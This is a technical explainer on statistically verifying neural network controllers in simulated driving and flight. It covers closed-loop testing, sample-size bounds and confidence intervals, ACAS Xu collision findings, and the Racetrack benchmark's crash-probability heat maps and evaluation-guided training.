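# Statistical verification of neural network controllers in simulated driving and flight

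## Testing a neural controller inside its loop

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a machine. At each step it takes the machine's current state or a sensor reading as input and returns the next action, such as a steering angle for a car or a turn command for an aircraft. Training determines what the network does in each situation, so engineers cannot check it by reading its logic as they would with ordinary software, and testing it by crashing real vehicles is too dangerous. They can instead run the controller thousands of times in a simulator with random surroundings, count the runs that break a requirement such as "reach the goal without a crash", and use the count to estimate how often the controller would break the requirement in general. This method, called statistical model checking (SMC), dates from the early 2000s. *Analyzing neural network behavior through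 deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) calls the method deep statistical model checking (DSMC) when a trained network makes every decision in the simulated system.

### Why single outputs do not settle the question

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that most research on verifying neural networks has looked at single calls, where the proof concerns the one output for one input. A controller's calls are connected, because each action moves the car and so changes the scene it receives as its next input. The controller and its surroundings running together in this way form a closed loop. An open-loop test feeds the network recorded or chosen inputs and inspects the outputs, which do not affect later inputs.

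ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from an intruder, and researchers compressed an early version of its decision table into 45 small neural networks. One much-studied property of these networks is that they command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) pointed out that proving this property does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on the commands that follow in later seconds. When they analyzed the whole loop, usually with less than a minute of computing, they found starting positions that led to near mid-air collisions even if the sensors were perfect and the aircraft obeyed every command instantly.

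Feedback can also enlarge errors. If a network that learned from human driving steers slightly too far left, the car reaches a position where the human drivers seldom were. The network has less training data for that position, so its next error may well be larger. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied a learner that sees only an expert's demonstrations, each $H$ steps long. They proved that in some systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error in operation that exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in $H$. This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die out quickly without intervention. The demonstrations fit two different systems, and a controller that imitates the expert well destabilizes one of them.

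This exponential growth in error is a worst case. The same researchers proved that the error stays limited if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states, and controllers that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the exponential growth. An engineer therefore can't conclude much from a small error per step until the controller has run in its loop.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared two published results for each of seven driving systems: how far its planned path strayed from the recorded human path, and its closed-loop driving score in the simulator CARLA. The rank correlation was −0.36, in the expected direction but too weak to distinguish from chance with seven systems. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest driving score. Newer open-loop scores, which check for collisions and progress,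 predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Still, the system that scored best on avoiding collisions came only fifth in the closed loop, which the researchers attribute to penalties for slow driving. They suggest that driving a little too slowly makes a difference of about 2% over a four-second recording, but over a whole route the car misses a green light, falls behind and eventually runs out of time.

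Wang and colleagues also report that one model's driving score varied by about 5 points between random seeds. A single closed-loop evaluation is therefore a noisy measurement, and interpreting it requires statistics.

### The procedure

A statistical test of a controller goes as follows.

1. Freeze the controller. Its weights must not change during the test.
2. Choose a probability distribution over starts and disturbances: where the other vehicles are, how the wind blows, how noisy the sensors are. For aircraft, engineers can fit such a distribution to recorded flights and call it an encounter model.
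3. Choose a time limit and a specification, a requirement that each run either meets or breaks.
4. Draw a start and disturbances at random, run the loop until it ends or reaches the limit, and score the recorded run as pass or fail. Repeat this $n$ times, independently.
5. From the share of passes, $\hat p$, infer the satisfaction probability $p$: the chance that a fresh random run meets the specification.

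A program does the scoring, so the specification has to be exact. Testers often write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give two examples:

$$\Diamond_{[0,100]}\,(d_{\text{goal}} < 10) \qquad\qquad \Box\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \,\wedge\, d_v < 100)$$

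The left formula requires that the distance to the goal drop below 10 feet at some moment in the next 100 seconds. The right one requires that two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision (NMAC), usually defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The choice between "reach" and "never" matters because a car that stays parked for the whole run satisfies "never crash" but not "reach the goal within 100 seconds".

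### From a decision process to a Markov chain

The probability $p$ has a definite value only if chance alone determines how a run unfolds. A Markov decision process (MDP) makes this precise, using a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, an initial state $s_0$, and a transition function $T$ that assigns to each state $s$ and available action $a$ a probability distribution $T(s,a)$ over the next state. A random start can be modeled as a random first step.

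An MDP leaves the choice of action open, so "the probability of a crash" has no single value in it. A reckless driver and a careful one produce different numbers on the same road. Now insert a fixed controller $\pi$, a function from states to actions. The transition function becomes

$$T_\pi(s) = T(s, \pi(s)),$$

and no choice remains. The result is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Say that on an icy stretch braking slows the car with probability 0.8 and lets it slide on with probability 0.2, while coasting always lets it slide on. If the network's output there is "brake", the chain keeps the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and coasting drops out of the model.

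The probability of a run is the product of its step probabilities, and $p$ is the total probability of all runs that meet the specification. Computing this sum is infeasible for a large system, but drawing one run is easy. The tester calls the network, draws the next state from $T_\pi(s)$, and repeats. This requires neither access to the network's weights nor storing the state space, so Gros and colleagues could have a network drive a car in a grid-based game and sample the outcome. Their version of the definition above uses finite sets, but sampling works the same way for simulators with continuous positions and speeds.

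### How many runs

Each run is now a coin flip with an unknown probability $p$ of passing. The simplest rule for the number of flips is the Hoeffding bound, which the SMC literature also calls the Okamoto bound:

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side to at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error bound of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a confidence of 95% ($\delta = 0.05$), this comes to 18,445 runs. If 97% of them pass, the tester may report a satisfaction probability between 96% and 98% at 95% confidence. This means that if many testers repeated the whole experiment, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true $p$. The 95% describes this method, not the share of runs that pass or any individual run. Increasing precision takes far more runs than increasing confidence.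 Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of runs, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence raises it only to 26,492.

The exact Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated from the binomial distribution. It contains every value of $p$ for which the probability of getting at most the observed number of passes and the probability of getting at least that number are both at least $\delta/2$. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends it over the Hoeffding bound. For the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it needs at most 9,701 runs, and its advantage over the Hoeffding bound is greatest when nearly every run passes. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it puts the failure probability below 0.37% at 95% confidence, compared with 4.3% for the Hoeffding bound.

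With either rule, the tester has to choose $n$ beforehand. Budde and colleagues show that if the tester instead recomputes the exact interval after every run and stops as soon as it looks narrow enough, the interval will be wrong more often than the stated confidence allows, because its width depends on the results so far. The mistake is common. Of ten SMC tools that let users request a given precision for a probability, they found only two whose default method had a proven guarantee.

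Sometimes a tester only wants to know that failures are rarer than some threshold. The zero-failure rule is much cheaper for this. If the failure probability were $\varepsilon$ or more, then $n$ independent runs would all pass with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the tester needs 459 runs. If all of them pass, the tester can conclude with 99% confidence that the probability of a run failing is below 1%.

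The two figures of 1% in this conclusion mean different things, and it is easy to run them together. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend writing such statements with one probability inside another:

$$\Pr_{\text{test}}\big[\,\Pr_{\text{run}}[\text{specification met}] \ge 1-\alpha\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over future runs, and the outer one is over the random draw of the test sample. Here $\alpha$ has the same role as $\varepsilon$ in the zero-failure rule.

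A controller that passes the test may still fail sometimes. One that crashes in one run out of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of completing all 459 runs without a crash. The other 37% of the time it fails the test, even though its failure probability is well under the 1% threshold, so a failed test does not show that a controller exceeds the threshold. Repeated attempts can also produce a misleading pass. A controller that fails in exactly 1% of runs has just under a 1% chance of passing, but a team that tests a hundred such controllers and reports only the passes will, more often than not, have at least one to report.

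### When failures are rare

The zero-failure rule becomes expensive for very safe systems. Showing at 99% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about 4.6 million clean runs. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Let $f(x)$ be the probability (or density) of a sequence of disturbances $x$ in the original model, and $g(x)$ its probability under the distribution that the tester actually draws from. The estimate of the failure probability is

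$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\text{run } x_i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one run out of 1,000, and the car crashes in half of those runs and in no others. The true failure probability is then 0.0005. If the tester makes the pedestrian appear in half of 1,000 runs, about 250 runs end in a crash. Each crash has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0005.

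Plain sampling would produce half a crash on average from the same 1,000 runs. The correction works only if $g$ gives some probability to every kind of failure that can occur under $f$. A tester who leaves out cyclists will underestimate the risk. If $g$ makes cyclists possible but very unlikely, the estimate may look steady for a long time and then jump when one causes a crash, because that run carries a huge weight. Adaptive versions of the method use early runs to find a better $g$. The sample-size rules for coin flips no longer apply directly, since a failed run can now have a weight above or below one.

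### What the result depends on

Running more simulations reduces only the statistical error. If the simulated tires grip better than real ones, a million runs will give a very precise estimate of the wrong probability. Li and colleagues point out that a guarantee about a model carries over to the real machine only if the assumptions connecting the two hold. In 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring, they found that many safety guarantees hold only for a declared region of starting states, and that authors seldom state what they assume about sensing and perception.

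The estimated failure probability can depend as much on the distribution of starts and disturbances as on the controller. If a controller fails in 20% of foggy runs and in no others, its failure probability is 0.2% when the tester puts fog in one run out of a hundred, and 2% when fog appears in one out of ten. The time limit also affects the result. A constant crash risk of 0.1% per minute adds up to about 6% over an hour, so one-minute runs provide little evidence about long trips. The result applies only to the exact network that the tester froze. Further training produces a different function, which needs its own runs.

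### Sampling, proof and falsification

Exhaustive reachability analysis computes every state the loop can reach, or a set guaranteed to contain them all. If that set contains no crash, the system is safe within the model, even under very unlikely disturbances. This method requires a mathematical model of the whole loop, and the computation quickly becomes infeasible as the system grows. Falsification searches for a run that fails, often guided by a measure such as the smallest distance between two vehicles. It gives engineers a concrete failure to study but does not estimate how often failures occur, and an unsuccessful search does not prove that the system is safe. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches also tend to settle on one failure and leave other kinds unexplored.

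Bak and Tran's work on the ACAS Xu networks allows a direct comparison of reachability analysis and random sampling. The reachability analysis proved safety only for a version that rounds the aircraft's state before each network call, and only for restricted speeds, for instance when the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Over the full range of speeds, the analysis served as falsification and found collisions that occur under the original networks. Uniform random sampling at equal altitude found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million runs. Sampling gave a collision frequency, which the reachability analysis could not, but it missed whole regions of failure. In the collisions from 150 million such runs, the ownship never flew faster than about 452 feet per second, while the reachability analysis had found a collision at 882.

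## The Racetrack benchmark: where a neural driver crashes

Racetrack began as a pencil-and-paper game. Players draw a track on squared paper, with a start line and a goal line, then drive a car from one to the other in as few moves as possible without hitting a wall. In the 1990s AI researchers turned it into a test problem for planning algorithms by making the car's controls fail at random. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues had a neural network drive the car and estimated how often it crashed from different cells of the track. Gros and colleagues extended the work in 2022 with a large study of how much computation such tests need. Racetrack leaves out nearly everything that makes real driving hard, but it is small enough for a computer to calculate exactly the best possible way to drive. Researchers can therefore separate the network's mistakes from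 risks that no driver could avoid.

### The rules

The track is a grid. The car's state consists of its cell $(x, y)$ and its velocity $(d_x, d_y)$, measured in cells per step. At each step the driver chooses an acceleration $(a_x, a_y)$. Each component is −1, 0 or 1, which makes nine possible actions. The car then moves like this:

$$(d_x', d_y') = \begin{cases}(d_x + a_x,\; d_y + a_y) & \text{with probability } 0.8\\ (d_x, d_y) & \text{with probability } 0.2\end{cases} \qquad (x', y') = (x + d_x',\; y + d_y')$$

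An action that fails does not stop the car, which carries on at its old velocity as it might on a slippery road.

A run ends when the car reaches a goal cell or crashes by leaving the grid or touching a wall. Every cell on the car's path counts, not only the one where it lands. In *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in "Deep Statistical Model Checking"*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues find the path by spacing points evenly along the straight line from the old cell to the new one, with one point for each unit of the larger velocity component, and rounding each point to the nearest cell.

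Say the car stands still at (4, 5) and the driver chooses (1, 0). With probability 0.8 the car gets velocity (1, 0) and moves to (5, 5). Otherwise it stays where it is.

A few steps later, the car is at (10, 5) with velocity (3, 0), and a wall is at (12, 5). The driver swerves with acceleration (0, 1). If the action works, the velocity becomes (3, 1) and the car lands at (13, 6). Its path climbs a third of a cell per column, so the heights 5.33, 5.67 and 6 round to 5, 6 and 6. The car passes through (11, 5) and (12, 6) and misses the wall. If the action fails, the car continues straight into the wall, so this move has a 20% risk of crashing. If the wall were at (12, 6) instead, the successful swerve would cause the crash, even though the landing cell is free.

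A safe driver has to slow down well before a corner, because braking takes several steps and any of them can fail. Suppose the car enters a dead end one cell wide at velocity (3, 0), with three free cells ahead and then a wall. If the driver brakes with (−1, 0) and every action works, the car moves two cells, then one, then none, and stops just in time. A single failure puts it into the wall, so it survives with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$.

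### What the network learned to maximize

The network's 15 inputs are the car's position and velocity (four numbers), its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three numbers that locate the goal. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and nine outputs, one per acceleration. Its 5,769 weights and biases make it very small by modern standards.

Gros and colleagues trained it with deep Q-learning. In this method each output estimates the return that the car will collect if it takes that acceleration now and the highest-rated one at every later step. The network drives, and after each step the training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the estimates closer to the rewards that actually followed. For a run of $T$ steps with reward $R_k$ at step $k$, the return is

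$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{T} 0.99^{\,k-1} R_k.$$

The car received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of between 20 and 50 for crashing. The researchers chose these values because they made training work. With harsher penalties, the car stood still or drove in circles, and with milder ones it crashed quickly.

Because the factor 0.99 rewards speed, a risky shortcut can be worth more than a safe route. A safe route that takes 40 steps is worth $100 \times 0.99^{39} \approx 67.6$. With a crash penalty of 50, a 20-step shortcut that ends in a crash at the last step 10% of the time is worth $0.99^{19} \times (0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 50) \approx 70.2$ on average. A network that maximizes the return will take the shortcut and crash in one run out of ten. A safety test has to measure crashes directly, because a high return alone does not show that a network drives safely.

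### The network as an action oracle

Gros and colleagues wrote the game as an MDP in JANI, a file format that several model-checking programs can read, and ran it in modes, the statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset. Where the MDP leaves the action open, modes could already choose one at random. The researchers added an option that passes the current state to the network at every step and takes the action it returns. They call a function used this way an action oracle. Because the toolset and the usual machine-learning libraries use different programming languages, modes reads the trained weights from a file and computes the network's output itself.

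Mazouni and colleagues note that testing a network as a black box in this way requires a formal, executable model of the whole task. Such a model is easy to supply for Racetrack, and the files for different maps differ only in the array that describes the grid.

A network may also return an action that the model does not allow in the current state. Gros and colleagues treat such a run as stalled. They add an extra state $\ddagger$ to the model, where the run goes and stays forever. Falling back on the network's highest-rated allowed action would hide a defect in the network being tested. A stalled run never crashes and never reaches the goal, so whether stalling counts as a failure depends on the specification.

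They used two:

$$\Diamond\, \text{crashed} \qquad\qquad \neg\text{crashed}\;\, \mathsf{U}\;\, \text{goal}$$

The crash probability is the probability that the first property holds, meaning that the car crashes at some point. The goal probability is the probability that the second holds, meaning that the car reaches the goal without crashing first. The two need not add up to one, because a car may circle or stand still until the run hits the limit of 10,000 steps. The researchers asked for an error bound of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at 95% confidence.

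### Crash probability, cell by cell

Gros and colleagues ran a separate test for each cell of the track, with the car starting there at rest, and colored the cell by the result, because a single number for the whole track would have hidden most of what went wrong. They tested three maps from the planning literature, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring, and used the network with the highest training return for each map.

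On Barto-small the network was fairly safe, with crash probabilities mostly below 0.1. On Barto-big and Ring the crash probability exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the track. It generally rose with distance from the goal, as expected, since a longer drive offers more chances to fail. The maps also showed local areas where crashes were more likely, such as the left turn shortly before the goal on Barto-small.

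These were the best networks that training had produced, judged by the usual measure. The training curve alone gave no sign that a car starting in some parts of Barto-big was more likely to crash than not.

The maps are based on tests that all start at velocity zero, but a car in the middle of a race passes through cells at speed. A cell with a low crash probability may therefore still be dangerous to enter fast. In the dead end above, a car that starts at rest three cells from the wall is in no danger, while one that arrives at speed three crashes almost half the time.

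### A slipperier road

Gros and colleagues next raised the failure rate from 20% to 50% on Barto-big without retraining the network. The probability of reaching the goal fell over much of the map. This result alone is hard to interpret, because a road on which half of all actions fail is dangerous for any driver.

The researchers settled the matter by computing the best achievable goal probability with mcsta, the toolset's exhaustive model checker. It uses value iteration, which starts with the value 1 for goal states and 0 for all others and then repeatedly applies

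$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s')\, V(s')$$

to every state that is neither a goal nor a crash. Here $T(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$. After enough rounds, $V(s)$ approaches the goal probability of a perfect driver who starts in $s$. This requires a value for every state, so it only works while the state space fits in the computer.

Even the optimal driver did not always reach the goal at 50% noise. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line and did clearly worse elsewhere, so the network, rather than the track, caused much of the danger.

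The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the optimal driver plans for 50% noise and the network was trained at 20%. The network may have picked speeds that were sensible at 20% noise. The gap therefore shows that this network does not cope with a much slipperier road, but it doesn't show that a network of this size couldn't learn to. Testing that would require training a network of the same size at 50% noise and evaluating it in the same way.

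### More training and a worse start

The heat maps also showed problems in the training. On Barto-big, the return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes and peaked at 90,000, so an engineer would normally keep the 90,000-episode network. Its probability of reaching the goal was higher overall, but it had dropped below 0.25 in an area near the start of the map.

An average can improve even if the results for one region get much worse. Suppose the goal probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for 5% of the starting cells and rises by 0.05 for the other 95%. The average still rises by $0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.7 = 0.0125$. If cars normally start in that 5% of cells, the network with the higher average is much worse in use.

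The maps of these two training snapshots show that extra training can do such damage without any sign in the training curve. Estimating how often this happens would require repeating the training many times from different random seeds.

The second problem concerned where training episodes begin. The networks described so far were trained from random cells across the map. Gros and colleagues also trained a network on Ring, where two routes lead to the goal, with every episode beginning on the start line. This network took about 17,000 episodes to reach the goal for the first time, while the network with random starts reached it almost at once. The first success happened to use the bottom route, which training then reinforced, and the network never learned to drive the top part of the track.

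The heat map clearly shows the untrained part of the track, which the training curves could not have shown. Even comparing the two curves is misleading, because random starts are often closer to the goal, so their returns are discounted less.

A car that always begins on the start line and takes the bottom route may never enter the region the network can't handle, but if the car has to drive from anywhere on the track, the network is useless over much of the map.

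### What the tests cost

One call to the network took between 1 and 4 milliseconds. Gros and colleagues describe this overhead as negligible, which is true for a single run. But a heat map has hundreds of cells, and a cell that needs 9,600 runs of 30 steps each requires 288,000 calls, which take between 5 and 19 minutes.

To see how the amount of computation grows with map size, the researchers refined the Barto-big map by replacing each cell with $N \times N$ smaller ones. The original grid is 30 by 33 cells. At $N = 5$, the refined grid is 150 by 165 and the MDP has almost 150 million states. For each size, they trained five networks and tested them from every cell of the track. The number of runs per cell hardly changed with map size. The time per cell grew roughly linearly, because the car needs more steps to get around a finer grid.

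The number of cells grows with $N^2$, and the whole study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor. Nearly all of that time comes from running a separate test for every cell. The tests are independent, so they can run in parallel on as many machines as are available.

How well the network drives also affects the cost. When the researchers tested networks from different stages of training, the barely trained ones were quick to test, those in the middle took longest, and the well-trained ones were quick again. They call this an easy-hard-easy pattern, and it follows from the variance of a coin flip. A run that passes with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. By the normal approximation, the number of runs needed for an error bound $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence is about

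$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives about 9,600 runs at $p = 0.5$ but only 1,800 at $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$. A network that nearly always crashes needs about as many runs as one that nearly always arrives, but takes less computing time because its runs end sooner.

The same effect appeared within a single map. The researchers compared a good and a bad network on the map with $N = 3$. Near the start line, the bad network hardly ever reached the goal, so testing it there took less time than testing the good one. In the first curve, it only sometimes got through, and testing it took much longer. They also tested a simple hand-written controller that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates toward the goal. In this example, testing it took more runs than testing the neural networks, because it drove more riskily and its results varied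 more.

### Is the 95% really 95%?

The number of runs can follow the easy-hard-easy pattern only if the tool determines that number while it is sampling. The Hoeffding bound would have required 18,445 runs for every cell. Many of the tools that Budde and colleagues examined lose their guarantee because of how they determine when to stop sampling.

One popular rule, named after the statisticians Chow and Robbins, recalculates the textbook normal interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough. This rule can stop too early. Suppose a cell has a goal probability of 0.97 and the tool must perform at least 50 runs before it may stop. All 50 runs succeed with probability $0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$. When they do, the observed variance is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1 and the tool stops with a wrong answer. This happens in 22% of cases, although the stated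 error rate is only 5%.

Budde and colleagues also measured such errors on 44 standard benchmark problems. The task in each is to estimate the average of an accumulated quantity, such as cost, which is harder to bound than a probability. At a nominal confidence of 95%, the Chow-Robbins rule produced intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time on 16 problems, by a statistically significant margin, and only 72% of the time in the worst case. The normal interval with a fixed sample of 1,000 runs did better but still fell short of 95% on 10 problems.

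This flaw probably does not affect the Racetrack results. Gros and colleagues state their error bound but not the method behind it. According to Budde and colleagues, earlier versions of modes used a method by Chen by default when the user asked for a given precision. In their checks, its intervals reached the promised confidence, though nobody has proved that they always do. Even if the intervals were somewhat too narrow, the main findings would stand, because the car is unsafe there whether the true crash probability is 0.50 or 0.53. The error would matter to someone who wanted to certify that a crash probability is below 1%.

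Newer versions of modes always perform the 9,701 runs that the Clopper-Pearson interval needs in the worst case at this precision. This provides a proven guarantee, but in easy cells where $p$ is 0.05, the tool now does about five times as many runs as the normal approximation requires. Budde and colleagues mention a compromise that keeps the guarantee. The tester uses part of the permitted error $\delta$ for a rough first estimate of $p$, then uses the rest to calculate how many more runs are needed given that estimate.

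### Hundreds of statements at once

Even with a sound interval method, a heat map has another statistical problem, because each cell comes with its own 95% statement. On a map with 500 track cells, up to 25 of these will be wrong on average. If each is wrong independently with probability 5%, the chance that all 500 are right is $0.95^{500}$, less than one in a hundred billion.

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem in modes, where many controllers are evaluated at once and all the intervals should hold simultaneously. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability among the statements. For 500 cells and an overall confidence of 95%, each cell gets $\delta = 0.05/500 = 0.0001$. By the Hoeffding bound, this raises the runs per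 cell from 18,445 to 49,518. Alternatively, the tester can keep the 18,445 runs and accept an error bound of 0.0164 instead of 0.01.

The correction only widens each interval on the heat map from ±1 to about ±1.6 percentage points, and a reader can then trust all the intervals at once. The uncorrected maps are also less misleading than the count of 25 wrong cells suggests, because most of those cells are wrong by very little. If the sample is just large enough for an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, the normal approximation puts the chance of an error above 0.02 at about 1 in 11,000 per cell. Sampling error therefore can't explain a whole region where the goal probability drops below 0.25.

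The correction does matter when picking out the most and least dangerous cells. The cell with the highest estimated crash probability is likely to have had more crashes in its sample than expected, just by chance, so its true value is probably a little lower. The reverse holds for the cell that looks safest. An engineer who wants to quote a figure for either cell should test it again with fresh runs.

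### From the grid to a real road

All of these intervals describe the game, which is easier than real driving. The network receives its exact position, velocity and distance to each wall. A real car has to estimate these from sensors, and errors in those estimates are a major source of failure. Gros and colleagues point out that a network that drives from camera images would need an extra component to turn each state of the model into an image, which they left for later work. The game also has no other vehicles, traffic rules or changes in the weather, and the car can only move in whole cells.

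The benchmark's model of slipperiness assumes that each action fails independently of the others, but real ice comes in patches. The car braking in the dead end needed three actions in a row to succeed, so with independent failures it crashes with probability $1 - 0.512 = 0.488$. If instead the road is icy for the whole maneuver with probability 0.2, making every action fail, and dry otherwise, each action still fails 20% of the time, but the car crashes with probability only 0.2. Where a driver has left enough room to survive one failure but not three in a row, patches may make a crash more likely, and a test with independent failures would then underestimate the risk.

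None of the crash probabilities apply to a real car, but the comparison between measures is still relevant. If the training return can fail to reveal a region where the network drives badly in a game with four state variables and perfect information, there is little reason to rely on it in a more complicated setting.

### Later tools

Several tools have since made this kind of test easier to run. TraceVis displays the results in three dimensions and in more detail than a flat heat map. MoGym lets users train a network directly on a JANI model and then evaluate it with modes. Gros and colleagues also used the measurements to guide further training. Hartmanns and Klauck used Racetrack to compare the neural approach with exhaustive model checking and with a method that samples many random controllers in *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*.

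MoGym requires a formal model, which most machine-learning benchmarks don't have. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement with a Python tool that works on any simulator with the widely used Gymnasium interface. The tool keeps running the simulator until the confidence interval is narrow enough or it reaches a limit on time or number of runs. By default it uses the standard interval methods, whose real confidence may be lower than stated. Users can instead choose methods with a proven guarantee, which roughly doubled the number of runs needed to estimate a probability in the researchers' experiments.

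The researchers used the tool to check training curves again, on Racetrack and other tasks. They paused training at regular intervals and measured the network in separate runs, without the random exploratory actions used in training. The training curve mostly lay outside the confidence interval of the measured return. On Racetrack, the network at the peak of the training curve performed substantially worse than the best one from the same training run. The researchers found some cases where the curve was accurate, but only by searching for them.

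They also tested a network on an extension of Racetrack with randomly generated tracks, in which the driver sees only its surroundings. It reached the goal in 84% of runs and hit a wall in 8%. The remaining runs did neither, and a test that measured only crashes would have counted them as successes. Measuring these and three other properties took about two minutes on one machine. The scaling study took 158,377 hours, largely because it produced a separate estimate for every cell, which could show where on the track the driver failed, while the newer test estimated one average over random starts.

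## The Racetrack benchmark: using the measurements in training

The heat maps show where a network drives badly, and so where to train it more. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros et al., 2023) automates this by pausing training at regular intervals, measuring the network with DSMC from every part of the map, and then training it more on the parts where it did badly. Gros and colleagues first published the method in 2021. Meerkamp had tried an earlier form of it in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Deep Statistical Model Refinement* (2020).

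### Why not train for the goal probability directly?

Gros and colleagues call these interruptions evaluation stages. The stages address two weaknesses of ordinary training. First, training maximizes an average, and a good average can hide a region where the network does badly. One of Meerkamp's maps has a narrow alley that is hard to drive through. After ordinary training, the network reached the goal 97.4% of the time averaged over all starting cells, but only 32.9% of the time when it started in the alley.

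The second is that the training reward differs from the goal probability and, as in the earlier example, can favor a risky shortcut. The simple remedy would be to give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, without discounting, since the average return would then equal the goal probability.

Meerkamp tried this on Barto-small. The network learned to drive reasonably well, then lost the ability within a few thousand episodes and never recovered it. Without a discount, a wasted step does not reduce the return, so in most states several actions have almost the same value, and small errors in the network's estimates determine which one it picks. In one test without noise, the car spent 30 steps moving back and forth among five cells. Forbidding the car to revisit states or cells did not prevent the network from losing its ability to drive.

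Gros and colleagues therefore kept the usual discounted reward, with penalties of 50 for a crash and 5 for choosing to remain at rest. They used the goal probability only to decide where the network should practice. Evaluation stages can thus make up for a lack of practice, but they can't correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior. Each update still pushes the network toward a higher return, so if a risky shortcut has the higher return, extra practice will teach the network to take it.

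### How an evaluation stage works

The procedure for Racetrack is as follows.

1. Train the network in the usual way for 10,000 episodes.
2. Divide the possible start states into regions $J_1, \dots, J_k$ and choose one representative state from each. On Racetrack, every free cell with the car at rest is a region of its own.
3. Pause training and run DSMC from each representative. Scale the result to lie between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and call it $E(J_i)$. It can measure the goal probability or the average return.
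4. Use these values to change the training priorities.
5. Train for another 10,000 episodes and go back to step 3.

There are two ways to carry out step 4. Evaluation-based initial distribution (EID) changes where episodes begin. If $\beta(J_i)$ is the ordinary probability of starting in region $J_i$, the new probability is

$$p(J_i) = \frac{(1 - E(J_i) + \epsilon_p)\,\beta(J_i)}{\sum_j (1 - E(J_j) + \epsilon_p)\,\beta(J_j)}.$$

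The constant $\epsilon_p$, set to 0.2, keeps training from abandoning any region completely. The 2021 version lacked this constant, and the researchers added it because it made training more stable and kept the network from forgetting what it had learned.

For example, three regions might be equally likely as starts and have goal probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.25. Their weights are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.95, which add up to 1.60. Dividing by this sum gives new starting probabilities of 15.6%, 25% and 59.4%. About 5,940 of the next 10,000 episodes will begin in the worst region, compared with 3,333 before. Without $\epsilon_p$, the starting probabilities would be 5%, 20% and 75%.

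Evaluation-based prioritized replay (EPR) leaves the starts alone. Deep Q-learning stores each step the car takes in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. EPR draws each stored step with a probability proportional to

$$\delta = (1 - E(J_i) + \epsilon_p)^{\alpha},$$

where $J_i$ is the region in which that step's episode began. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the priorities differ, and the experiments used $\alpha = 1$.

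Suppose the buffer holds 60,000 steps from episodes that began in the best of the three regions, 30,000 from the middle one and 10,000 from the worst, where the car soon crashes. Uniform sampling would draw 10% of samples from the worst region's episodes. The priorities 0.25, 0.40 and 0.95 raise that share to 26%.

Meerkamp also tried setting the priority by the cell where the step itself took place, but dropped this method because it often favored steps from which the network learned little.

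### Gains in the hard parts of the map

Gros and colleagues tested the method on Barto-big and two maps of their own, River and Maze, which contain dead ends that the car has to back out of. Actions failed 50% of the time on Barto-big and River and 10% of the time on Maze. They also used MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds. In their version, the controller turns or moves one cell at a time past six randomly moving obstacles.

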